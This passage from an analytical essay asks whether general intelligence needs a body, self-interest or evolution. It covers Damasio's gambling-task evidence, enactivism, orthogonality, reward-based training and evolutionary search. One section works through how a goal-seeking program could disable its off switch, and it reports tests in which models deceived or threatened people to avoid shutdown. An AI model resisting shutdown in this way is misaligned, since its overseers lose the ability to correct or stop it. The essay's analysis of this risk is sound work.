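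Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. The original experimenters had asked only broad questions, such as how the players felt about the game. Maia and McClelland had 20 students rate each deck and estimate how often it lost and how much. After 20 cards, most of the students already gave their highest rating to one of the two decks with the best results so far. Throughout the game, they tended to know the right choice more reliably than they made it. Conscious knowledge could therefore explain their good choices, although Maia and McClelland accept that they did not rule out an unconscious signal.

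They also had a different explanation for the patients' choices. The bad decks look good at first, since deck B pays $100 repeatedly before its first loss, so the patients may have had trouble giving up a choice that used to pay. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah had tested this by reordering the cards so that the bad decks had no early advantage. The patients then played about as well as healthy people.

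In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that their theory never depended on what players knew. It holds that knowledge does not reliably lead to good decisions without an emotional signal, as with patients who chose decks they knew to be bad. They added that giving up a choice that used to pay requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is a somatic marker. This reply defends the theory, but if any signal that changes someone's mind can count as a somatic marker, it is hard to see what result would refute the theory.

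Later results have mostly contradicted the claim that players' bodies respond differently to good and bad decks before the players know which are which. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, combined the detailed questions with skin recordings. Most players had useful knowledge after about 40 cards, and before then their anticipatory sweating did not differ between good and bad decks. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, pooled 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between anticipatory sweating and success, so sweating accounts for about 5% of the variation in success between players. They suspect that even this is too high, because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published.

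The task is also an imprecise measure. Chiu and colleagues found that Maia and McClelland's healthy students drew far more cards from deck B than from deck A, although the two lose equally in the long run. Deck B's frequent wins apparently attracted them, which neither side had predicted. *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues, 2025) describes stroke patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, who did as badly as patients with frontal damage.

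Even if Damasio is right about people, his evidence only weakly supports the idea that a machine needs a body or a stake in its own survival. His patients kept most of their intelligence, and Bechara and colleagues report that such patients make better decisions than healthy people on certain tasks. His theory also allows for an "as-if loop", in which the brain represents a bodily reaction without the body producing it. In 2001 the psychologists North and O'Carroll gave the gambling task to people with spinal cord injuries, who get much less feedback from their bodies, and found that they did about as well as other people.

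A very simple program can learn the game without feelings. It keeps an average *V* for each deck and, after the *n*th card from that deck brings a result *r*, updates the average by the rule *V* ← *V* + (*r* − *V*)/*n*. After ten cards from each deck, its averages are −$25 for A and B and +$25 for C and D, so it chooses C and D. That takes 40 cards, about as many as most of Fernie and Tunney's players needed. Payoffs in real life are seldom so regular, but the programs that mastered chess and Go ignored most possible moves by using a learned estimate of how promising a position was. Damasio gives feelings a similar role. His work supports the claim that an intelligent system needs some quick way of judging options as good or bad.

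### Something to lose

Enactive theorists, who regard thinking as part of how a living creature keeps itself going, would say that the program judges nothing and that its dollars matter only to the people who wrote it. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a living cell as a system that continually makes the parts that keep it in existence, including its own membrane. They called this autopoiesis, or self-production. A common example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which is good for the bacterium because it will die without food. Birhane and McGann's "precariousness" is the same idea applied to language. *Shared worlds, shared minds*, a 2025 paper on AI, similarly describes organisms learning what matters to them by sensing their internal states.

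As an argument about intelligence, this needs several steps:

1. An intelligent system must be able to tell what is relevant from what is not.
2. Things are relevant only to a being for which events can go well or badly.
3. Events can go well or badly only for a being that has to keep itself going and could fail.
4. So only a being that can perish can be intelligent.

The third step is the doubtful one. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just one difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing environment, and that a sufficiently demanding goal of another kind could make a program just as intelligent. An enactive theorist can answer that a goal typed into a program belongs to the person who typed it. This may be so, but it is unclear why ownership should affect how well the system performs. A good surgeon, for example, attends to every relevant detail of an operation even though only the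 patient's life is at risk.

Language models are a harder case for the argument, because they can find the one clause that matters in a long contract despite having nothing at stake. The inheritance objection is a better defence here. The models learned what is relevant from people who could lose money, health and friends, and whose writing reflected those concerns. If so, beings that can perish may have been needed for this kind of intelligence to arise, but a system that cannot perish can still use what they wrote.

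### Giving a machine an inside

In April 2026 Damasio, Akila Kadambi and three other researchers proposed in the journal *Neuron* that AI systems need internal embodiment but do not need to copy human biology, according to McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*. A machine would only have to simulate the regulating role that hunger, fatigue and other internal states play in people. Kadambi expects this to make AI more cautious, because today's systems have "no built-in costs", whereas an animal that takes foolish risks may die. A system with simulated internal states might admit that it is unsure, or look for more information, instead of guessing.

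The same five researchers had given more detail in a 2025 preprint. Kadambi and colleagues define internal embodiment as a system's lasting model of its own internal state, and suggest variables such as energy, heat stress and arousal. These would rise and fall, changing which actions were rewarding for the system. In one proposed test, a model would have to keep its simulated energy and temperature steady by "resting" or looking for "food", even when this interfered with its assigned task. In another, several systems would share an environment in which each one's state affected the others', and researchers would see whether they helped one another. Kadambi and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple learning programs helped each other only when their internal states were linked.

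The proposal is testable, but so far there is little evidence that internal states would make a language model more intelligent. Kadambi and colleagues write that nobody had yet given such a model internal embodiment in the biological sense. Their main example of what current models lack is the moving-dots test, but failing it might only show that the models process visual input poorly. They also point out that when a dinner guest asks where the salt is, a person works out what the guest wants, where they themselves are and how to reach the salt cellar. Locating oneself and reaching for the salt involve a body, but neither obviously involves internal states such as hunger or temperature.

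A strict enactive theorist would object that simulated hunger puts nothing at risk, because a programmer can set the energy variable back to 100 if it reaches zero. Engineers may not mind, since they want better behaviour, not a living machine. The more practical difficulty is that a system that puts its own stability before its assigned task has acquired a limited form of self-interest, and much of the worry about advanced AI concerns machines that protect themselves in ways that harm people. Designers could link the system's internal state to the welfare of others, much as Stross's imagined assistant perceived its user's needs as its own, but this would reduce the danger only if the link held in situations they had not foreseen.

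### Selfishness as an adaptation

Singularitarians had long argued that self-interest is an accident of our history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a leading singularitarian and now better known for warning that AI could kill everyone, made this case in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length plan for a benevolent machine. In a section titled "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait", he argued that animals have goals centred on themselves because natural selection favoured those that looked after themselves and their offspring. A designed mind undergoes no similar selection, so its goals could concern the world in general and refer to the machine only where that was useful.

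*The Selfish Machine* traces a similar argument back to Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who wrote in 2019 that AI systems need not want to dominate anyone, because natural selection did not produce them. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, disagrees with Yudkowsky on almost everything else about AI risk.

The argument is sound but limited. If a trait exists because it helped animals to leave descendants, we have no reason to expect it in something without ancestors, though there may be other ways to acquire it. In September 2000 a member of a mailing list suggested that a superintelligence developed by humans would be a product of millions of years of evolution. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, replied that evolution would have shaped its makers, and that we cannot automatically conclude that it would behave as they do. That was a good answer when people expected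 programmers to write a mind line by line. It is weaker for language models, because they learn by imitating what evolved beings wrote, including a great deal about wanting to live.

Competition could also make AI systems selfish. *the selfish machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an argument by Dan Hendrycks, the first author of *A Definition of AGI*, that companies and armies are already putting AI systems through a kind of natural selection. If the systems that spread most are the ones best at getting themselves kept and copied, they may come to behave selfishly without anyone intending it. Selfishness would then be a possible result of how people use AI, but still not a requirement of intelligence.

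### Any goal with any intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised Yudkowsky's point in 2012 as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. By that definition, a machine that used brilliant chemistry and engineering to count the grains of sand on a beach would be intelligent, even if its goal were pointless. If the thesis is true, a machine could be highly intelligent and indifferent to its own survival.

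Bostrom accepts some minor exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a machine whose goal was to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long. Some philosophers raise a more serious objection. They think that some things are objectively worth wanting, and that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover them and change its goals. Bostrom's definition of intelligence avoids this objection, because a being could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever insight those philosophers have in mind.

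On the question of self-interest, the weak point of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is its assumption that someone can give a system a goal without making it a living thing, which enactive theorists deny. The thesis also covers only which combinations of goals and abilities are possible, so it is little help in predicting which ones training will produce. Still, the burden of proof seems to fall on those who say intelligence requires self-interest, since Bostrom needs only one capable system that does not care whether it survives, and they have to explain why there could never be one.

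### An oracle that waits for questions

Four academics, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, argued in *Nature* that current AI is generally intelligent, and they think language models already separate intelligence from autonomy. In a passage that Daily Nous reproduces, they concede that present models do not form independent goals and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. But they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked, and they would consider such an oracle intelligent even if it never acted unprompted.

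Will Conner thinks this argument is much too hasty. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to apply knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in response to new situations and pursue those goals adaptively. If so, a system without agency could not be generally intelligent, however good its answers. Chen and colleagues add that we should not confuse intelligence with autonomy just because humans have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Conner replies that neither remark addresses the concern.

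Conner is right that the oracle comparison assumes what it should prove, because anyone who thinks general intelligence requires agency will deny that the oracle has it. But his own requirement, that a system form new goals in response to new situations, is fairly easy to meet. A coding agent told to fix a fault may decide to reproduce the fault, then to write a test, then to replace an outdated library when the test fails. These goals are new, although they all serve a goal that somebody gave the agent. Conner's requirement excludes such an agent only if the new goals must be *final* ones, wanted for their own sake, and he gives no reason why they must be.

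Some cognitive work seems to require judgement about what is worthwhile, as well as the ability to follow instructions. A good scientist chooses which problem is worth ten years of work, and a novelist decides what to write about. A user can ask a machine to make this kind of choice too, by telling it to find a neglected problem and work on it. The machine needs judgement to do this, but it can have that judgement without wanting anything for itself.

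### Why a selfless machine might protect itself

Intelligent machines might resist being switched off, even though Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments seem to imply that they wouldn't object. Other work from the same camp, some of it by Bostrom, explains why. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal-seeking system would try to preserve itself, acquire resources and prevent changes to its goals. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence, because systems with different final goals would pursue the same instrumental ones. In the standard illustration, which Econlib repeats, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't hate anyone, but it would still try to improve itself, control resources and convince its programmers that it was friendly, since all of these would help it make more paperclips.

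Suppose a program's only goal is to have as many pages as possible of an old archive translated over the next 100 days. It translates 1,000 pages a day. It learns that there is a 20% chance that the archivist will switch it off tonight, in which case nobody will do the work. It could spend the first day disabling the switch.

- If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 100,000 = 80,000 pages.
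- If it disables the switch, it loses a day's work and translates 99,000 pages.

So the program disables the switch, although its goal does not mention its own existence. More generally, let *p* be the chance of a shutdown, *V* the number of pages translated if the program keeps running, *W* the number that others would translate if it stopped, and *c* the number of pages it would lose by resisting. The program does better by resisting whenever *p*(*V* − *W*) > *c*.

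Each part of the formula suggests an objection. If a newer program would take over and translate 1,200 pages a day, *W* is 120,000, and being switched off would serve the first program's goal better than continuing to run. If its goal is only to translate the current page, *V* is a single page, and a day spent on the switch would be wasted. If it has no information that the switch exists, it has no *p* to act on. Engineers can also raise *c* by putting the switch out of reach.

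Another objection is that a shutdown may be evidence that the program is doing its job badly. The archivist might switch it off only because the translations were full of mistakes. Carrying on would then produce thousands of bad pages, so a program that cared about good translations should let the archivist decide. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues showed mathematically that a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is uncertain about what people want and expects them to know better. This reason weakens as the machine becomes surer of its own judgement.

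The argument also assumes a system that compares the long-run results of its options and picks the best. A trained network may instead follow habits that worked in training and never consider being switched off. So it is too strong to say that "almost any goal" leads to self-preservation. Self-preservation follows for a planner that has a long-term goal, knows that people might stop it and expects nobody else to do the job as well. Companies are building agents to take on longer projects, so more agents will meet these conditions.

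In 2025 and 2026, evaluators found that some AI models disobeyed, deceived or threatened people to avoid being shut down or replaced, mostly in artificial tests designed to elicit this behavior. It is hard to tell whether the behavior shows that the models have interests of their own, because they learned from human writing, in which people try to stay alive and fictional computers refuse to be switched off.

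A model that resists replacement can do damage even if it is only imitating what it has read, but the cause determines whether its resistance is evidence that intelligence leads to self-interest. Experiments could help to identify that cause. If the model stops resisting once it learns that its replacement will finish the job, it was probably protecting itself only in order to finish the job. If it resists even when it has no task, it may value its survival for its own sake or be imitating stories about machines that fight for their lives. Training a similar model on text without such stories would help to distinguish these two explanations.

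### Does reward supply the motive?

If intelligence requires some way of judging outcomes as good or bad, training with rewards is an obvious way to give a machine one. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls thinks animals get theirs in a comparable way. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he defines a reward as anything an animal will work for, and emotions as the states that rewards and punishments produce. He estimates that genes specify about a hundred basic rewards and punishers, such as sweet tastes and pain, and says animals learn to value other things by association. On this account, our basic rewards come from natural selection, but an engineer could choose different ones for a machine.

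In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that machines will soon learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They think training on human writing and human ratings will hold machines back, since a rater can approve of a cake recipe without baking the cake. They want rewards based on what happens in the world, such as whether the person who ate the cake enjoyed it. Someone who wants to get fitter could have an assistant rewarded for changes in their heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the user's feedback would adjust which measurements counted. Such an assistant would have strong goals, but they would all concern the user.

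Ma and Narayanan broadly agree with an earlier claim by Silver and others that maximising a sufficiently complex reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour, but add that the reward must reflect something useful in the real world. This supports the possibility of motivation without self-interest but does not guarantee it, because training strengthens whatever tendencies led to high scores rather than giving the machine a description of the reward. An assistant rewarded for its user's step count might learn to encourage walking or to shake the step counter. A trained model can also keep working without any reward, so reward may be needed for intelligence to arise but not for it to operate.

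Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, doubts that a very intelligent machine should have goals in the world. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain events without trying to influence them. One part would generate theories to fit the data, and another would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more probable theories. If asked whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, the system would give a probability and have no preference about whether anyone took the drug. Training would reward accurate probabilities, so the design still involves a standard of success, but one that applies only to the answers.

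A system that only makes predictions cannot carry out the experiments that science requires. Bengio and his colleagues suggest that it could recommend the experiment that would best distinguish between competing theories, and leave people to carry it out. They also recognise that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out the answer. The goal would then come from the user, but nearly all the intelligence would come from a machine with no interests of its own. Developers have trained the most capable systems of 2026 to act as well as to predict, so it is uncertain whether accurate prediction alone can take a machine to human level.

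## Could anything other than evolution produce general intelligence?

On Rolls's account, natural selection determined the basic rewards that people learn from. It also built the brains that do the learning, over hundreds of millions of years and without foresight. Some people conclude that if such a process could produce human intelligence, engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. Others think intelligence may be so intricate that only a process as long and wasteful as evolution could have produced it.

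### From evolution to engineering

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, states the hopeful version in two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce human-level AI before long.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He concludes that people will build human-level AI unless a disaster, deliberate prevention or a lack of interest stops them. Stross could accept all of this, because he argued in 2011 that developers would not be interested in building it.

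Someone could reject the argument by claiming that evolution had supernatural help, needed enormous luck, or followed a history too complicated for anyone to repeat. Chalmers responds by inserting "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises. Anyone who attributes intelligence to a miracle or extraordinary luck must then deny the first premise, and the second becomes easier to accept. The new wording doesn't answer the objection about a complicated history.

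Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the second premise could rest on either of two ideas. Engineers might rerun evolution on a computer, or they might find some other method, encouraged by the fact that a blind process solved the problem. They break the second idea into four steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, producing human intelligence is not hard for evolution.
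3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The third step needs support from outside the argument, because engineers do not always match evolution. No one has built a machine that grows from a seed and makes copies of itself out of air, water and soil, as weeds do. Shulman and Bostrom concentrate on the second step, which is weaker than it looks.

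### Only the winners are there to ask

Our own existence does not obviously show that intelligence was easy to evolve. Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life, or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Either way, everyone who wonders how likely it was lives on a planet where it happened. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

How much it weakens the argument depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom use an example in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to estimate the chance that the coin landed heads.

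Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Heads and tails start out equally likely. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so learning that you are in one of them raises the probability of heads to 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses under which more people exist. Tails then starts out a hundred times as likely as heads, and your room number exactly cancels that advantage, so the probability of heads is 50%.

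Under the self-indication assumption, our existence nearly rules out the idea that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, because there would be many more beings like us if it were easy. Shulman and Bostrom show that a believer in the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence made the hard scenario a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy one. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence isn't evidence either way, so we have to look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't bias.

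### Octopuses, crows and locks

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved at least once, among our own ancestors. It does not guarantee that anything similar evolved elsewhere, so cases where intelligence evolved separately are informative. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

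These cases suggest that animals with simple nervous systems can evolve memory, flexible learning and tool use without rare luck. Shulman and Bostrom admit that the nervous system could have been a fluke, since all these animals inherited it. The animals could also have inherited some less obvious lucky trait. Eyes, for example, evolved in many separate lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. There might also be no route from an octopus's abilities to ours, just as there is none from a chess program's.

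The first species to reach human-level intelligence takes over the planet and may prevent others from following. We would therefore expect to be the only such species even if the last stretch of evolution to that level were easy, so the absence of others doesn't show that this stretch was the hard one.

The timing of evolution provides another clue. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who each have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. We hear only from those who succeed. Some locks would take an hour on average and others a million years. Among the people who succeed, all the hard locks take about the same time, because only very lucky people got through the hardest ones. The time left over after the last lock is also about as long as the time between one hard lock and the next. Less time left over therefore suggests more hard locks.

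Earth may stay habitable for about 1.1 billion more years out of a total of roughly 5.5 billion, so intelligence evolved about 80% of the way through. If intelligence requires *n* very improbable steps in sequence, then among planets where it evolves, the share where it evolves this early is 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 21% for seven steps, about 1% for twenty, and one in five billion for a hundred. This model therefore makes hundreds of such steps extremely unlikely, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

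Even one improbable step could cause trouble, however. The model limits the number of improbable steps but not how improbable each one was, and the change that gave humans language might have been such a step. The physicist Brandon Carter, who began this line of reasoning, saw no reason why intelligence should typically take about as long to evolve as a planet lasts. Since it did not arrive early on Earth, he concluded that it typically takes far longer than that, and that we were lucky.

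So the evidence supports the second step only moderately. It is strongest for the period between the first nervous systems and animals like crows. Engineers also don't have to repeat everything that evolution did. For example, they can run a computer on mains electricity without first developing the chemistry that powers a cell.

### What a rerun would cost

The other idea was to repeat evolution on a computer, and Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation that would take. They assumed that a program would have to simulate the nervous systems of the animals involved:

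- The world has about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. With a fruit fly's 10<sup>5</sup> neurons each, they have 10<sup>24</sup> neurons in total. Counting all other animals raises this to perhaps 10<sup>25</sup>.
- Simulating one neuron for one second takes about a thousand operations with a simple model. A very detailed model could take about 10<sup>10</sup>, and a very coarse one might take only one.
- Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means running everything a billion (10<sup>9</sup>) times faster than life.

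Multiplying these gives between 10<sup>34</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second for a year. Shulman and Bostrom put the low end at 10<sup>31</sup>, which does not follow from their inputs. A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the run would take at least 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> operations.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in 2020. According to Epoch AI, she assumed about 10<sup>21</sup> animals alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm on average, and arrived at about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. She based another estimate on the computation one human brain performs between birth and age 32. For comparison, Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the largest known training run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Many of the newest models have no published figure, so larger runs may exist.

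| What the computation is for | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Cotra's estimate from one human brain growing up | about 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Cotra's estimate for evolution | about 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Shulman and Bostrom's estimate for evolution, with the low end corrected | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

By Cotra's estimate, repeating evolution would take about a hundred trillion times as much computation as training GPT-6 Astra. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, training a model would take as much computation as repeating evolution in 22 years. But much of the growth came from companies spending more each year, and they would run out of money long before then.

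A well-designed rerun of evolution might need much less computation. Much of natural evolution had little to do with intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup>, 10<sup>10</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>, and that they have no good way to tell which. But their figures leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings, which would be infeasible if the simulated world had to be accurate down to its atoms. Letting the creatures evolve in real robots would avoid that simulation but might take millions of years.

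The table also shows that engineers are using far less computation than evolution did. Training GPT-6 Astra took close to the amount Cotra estimated from a single human upbringing. If AI reaches human level with anything like this amount, it will have skipped nearly all of evolution's computation, perhaps partly because it learned from human text.

### Is a brain too complex to engineer?

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that engineers can succeed by any route. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book that first appeared in 2022, hold that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, lays out their reasoning, which comes down to this:

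1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human mind and brain in software.
3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No such model of a complex system is possible.
5. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

In the technical sense used here, a complex system's behaviour can depend on its distant past, and averaging over many cases loses information that matters. What a friend says next, for example, may depend on a quarrel ten years ago, which no average over other people's friendships would reveal. A pendulum, by contrast, is simple because its current position and speed determine its next swing. Landgrebe and Smith add that even an approximate model of a complex system fails, because its errors grow exponentially.

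Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, rejects the fourth step as it stands. Mathematicians have proved that some things are impossible, for example that no program can correctly determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of that kind. They show at most that no *existing* mathematics is adequate. They then argue that the necessary advance would be greater than the invention of calculus and that leading physicists have ruled it out. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

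His objection to the second step is more important. He distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing its inner workings, from simulating it, which means producing the same results by any method. A machine needs only to perform within the range of human ability, and people get by with rough and incomplete models of the world. A self-driving car does not need a mathematical guarantee of safety to drive as safely as a person. A hot-air balloon pilot does not need to track the atoms in the balloon, and would fly worse by trying. Engineers also build steam engines and computers, which even Landgrebe and Smith count as complex systems.

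Evolution is also a problem for Landgrebe and Smith's argument, because natural selection produced brains without a mathematical model of anything. Building a complex system therefore can't require a model of it. Developers who train a neural network don't model the brain either. They set up a process that improves the network and see what it produces. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that natural selection worked with living matter, and that software can never do what living matter does. That may be true, but it is a separate claim, and the mathematics of complex systems doesn't establish it.

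They regard language as both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, and they also predicted that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Chatbots trained on a large but finite body of text now respond appropriately most of the time. They still make mistakes, but people misunderstand each other too. *Show Notes for Episode 3*, from a podcast on which Landgrebe was a guest, summarises his more recent position. He holds that history shapes minds in a way that cannot be undone. He accepts that language models produce persuasive text, which concedes much of what they can do, but argues that they do not grasp meaning in open situations.

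### What the genome provides

Engineers who do without evolution need another source for whatever it gave us. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in "A critique of pure learning" (2019) that evolution gave animals most of their abilities ready-made. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, and a foal can walk within hours of birth. Hopi Hoekstra's team found that mice of two related species dig burrows of different shapes, even when raised in laboratory cages with no chance to dig. Zador concluded that animals learn so quickly because their brains are already wired for what they need to learn.

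Zador also calculated how much wiring the genes could specify. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, so it holds about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with a thousand or more connections each, so at least 10<sup>14</sup> connections. Picking out one neuron among 10<sup>11</sup> takes log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>11</sup> ≈ 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need at least 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genes must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain, such as which kinds of cell connect to which. Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck*, and suspects it helps by favouring rules that work in many situations.

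He and his colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks in 2024. They trained a small network to generate the connections of a much larger one, so that the small network acted as a genome. They compressed several standard designs by a factor of hundreds or more. Before any training of their own, the large networks sometimes performed almost as well as fully trained ones. On harder problems, the compressed wiring also helped the networks learn new tasks.

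Zador's argument shows that learning needs a good starting point, but not that natural selection has to supply it. He thinks training an artificial network corresponds to evolution as much as to an animal's learning, because training starts from random connections and has to do the work of both. Comparing a language model, which needs an enormous amount of data, with a child, who learns from little, therefore somewhat understates how efficiently the model learns.

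The genomic bottleneck also limits how much evolution can have contributed. Any knowledge of the world that our genes build into the brain must fit into 750 megabytes, along with the instructions for the rest of the body. A short set of instructions can still be hard to find, like the combination to a safe. But once someone has found a good design, others can copy it without repeating the search.

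In 2019 Zador thought that AI was far from matching the intelligence of a dog or a mouse, and that human intelligence might be only a small step beyond a mouse's. Language models have since become good at desk work without any of a mouse's physical skills, so inborn wiring like a mouse's may matter a good deal for moving around but very little for drafting a contract.

### Evolving bodies in a simulator

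Evolution shapes bodies as well as brains, and a body might make learning easier or harder. Agrim Gupta, Silvio Savarese, Surya Ganguli and Li Fei-Fei of Stanford University studied this in "Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution" (2021). They evolved simulated creatures, each with a round head and branching, jointed limbs.

Each run started with 576 random bodies. Each creature had to learn to control its body by trial and error over 5 million steps of simulated time. The program then compared creatures in groups of four, copied the best body in each group with a random change, such as an extra limb or a stronger joint, and removed the oldest creatures. Offspring inherited the body but nothing that the parent had learned. Each run included about 4,000 bodies in total.

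The researchers evolved separate populations in three worlds. In the easiest, creatures crossed flat ground. In the next, they crossed hills, steps and rubble. In the hardest, they also had to push a box to a target. The researchers then had the most successful bodies from each world learn eight new tasks, such as climbing a slope or moving a ball. Bodies from the hardest world did better than those from flat ground on most tasks, and their lead grew when the creatures had only a fifth as much time to practise.

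The bodies also became easier to learn with. After about ten generations, creatures needed roughly half as much practice to perform as well as their early ancestors, even though the program had selected them only for how well they performed at the end of training. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that evolution could make what ancestors learned with effort come easily to their descendants. The later bodies tended to be more stable and use less energy, which presumably left less for the controlling network to learn.

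This is good evidence that a well-shaped body can make learning to move easier, and that demanding surroundings produce better bodies. It doesn't extend to reasoning, since the creatures only walked, climbed and pushed things. It also doesn't show that such a body has to evolve, because an engineer could build the last creature of a run directly from its description, and it would learn just as fast.

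### Evolution as a tool

Engineers also use evolutionary search to improve programs. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, starts with a program and an automatic test that scores it. A language model suggests changes. The test scores each new version, and the system stores the best ones, along with some kept only because they differ from the others. It then gives the language model a selection of the stored versions and prompts it for further changes.

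AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, which applied a 1969 discovery by the mathematician Volker Strassen twice, took 49. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which saved the company 0.7% of its computing resources worldwide. Other researchers soon released open versions of the same design.

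The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced the same month, applies the method to an AI agent's own code. The agent proposes changes to the tools and procedures it uses for programming, and the system archives working versions, each of which can produce further ones. Over 80 rounds, the agent went from fixing 20% of the real software faults in a standard test to fixing 50%. Its underlying language model did not change, so the system improved how the agent used its intelligence more than the intelligence itself.

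These systems differ from natural selection in three ways. A person decides what counts as success, as in any imitation of evolution. The variations are educated guesses by a model trained on an enormous amount of human code, whereas genetic mutations arise regardless of what the animal needs. And the programs don't have to stay alive or find food between tests. AlphaEvolve can therefore make progress in thousands of trials where random mutation would need vastly more, but its success doesn't show what evolution could do without intelligent help.

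Ordinary training is even less like natural selection, which largely explains how it can need so much less computation. An animal's death provides almost no information about which of its genes were at fault. Training a neural network uses calculus to work out, for every connection at once, whether making it slightly stronger or weaker would reduce the error. Testing a trillion connections one at a time would mean running the network a trillion times. Calculus gives all trillion answers with about three times the computation of a single run.

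### Could a mind's history matter in itself?

A designed system might do everything an evolved one does and still lack something because of how it came about. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an extreme case in which lightning strikes a swamp, destroys him and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson held that Swampman does not recognise anyone, because it has never met them, and that it means nothing by the word "house", because it never learned the word from contact with houses.

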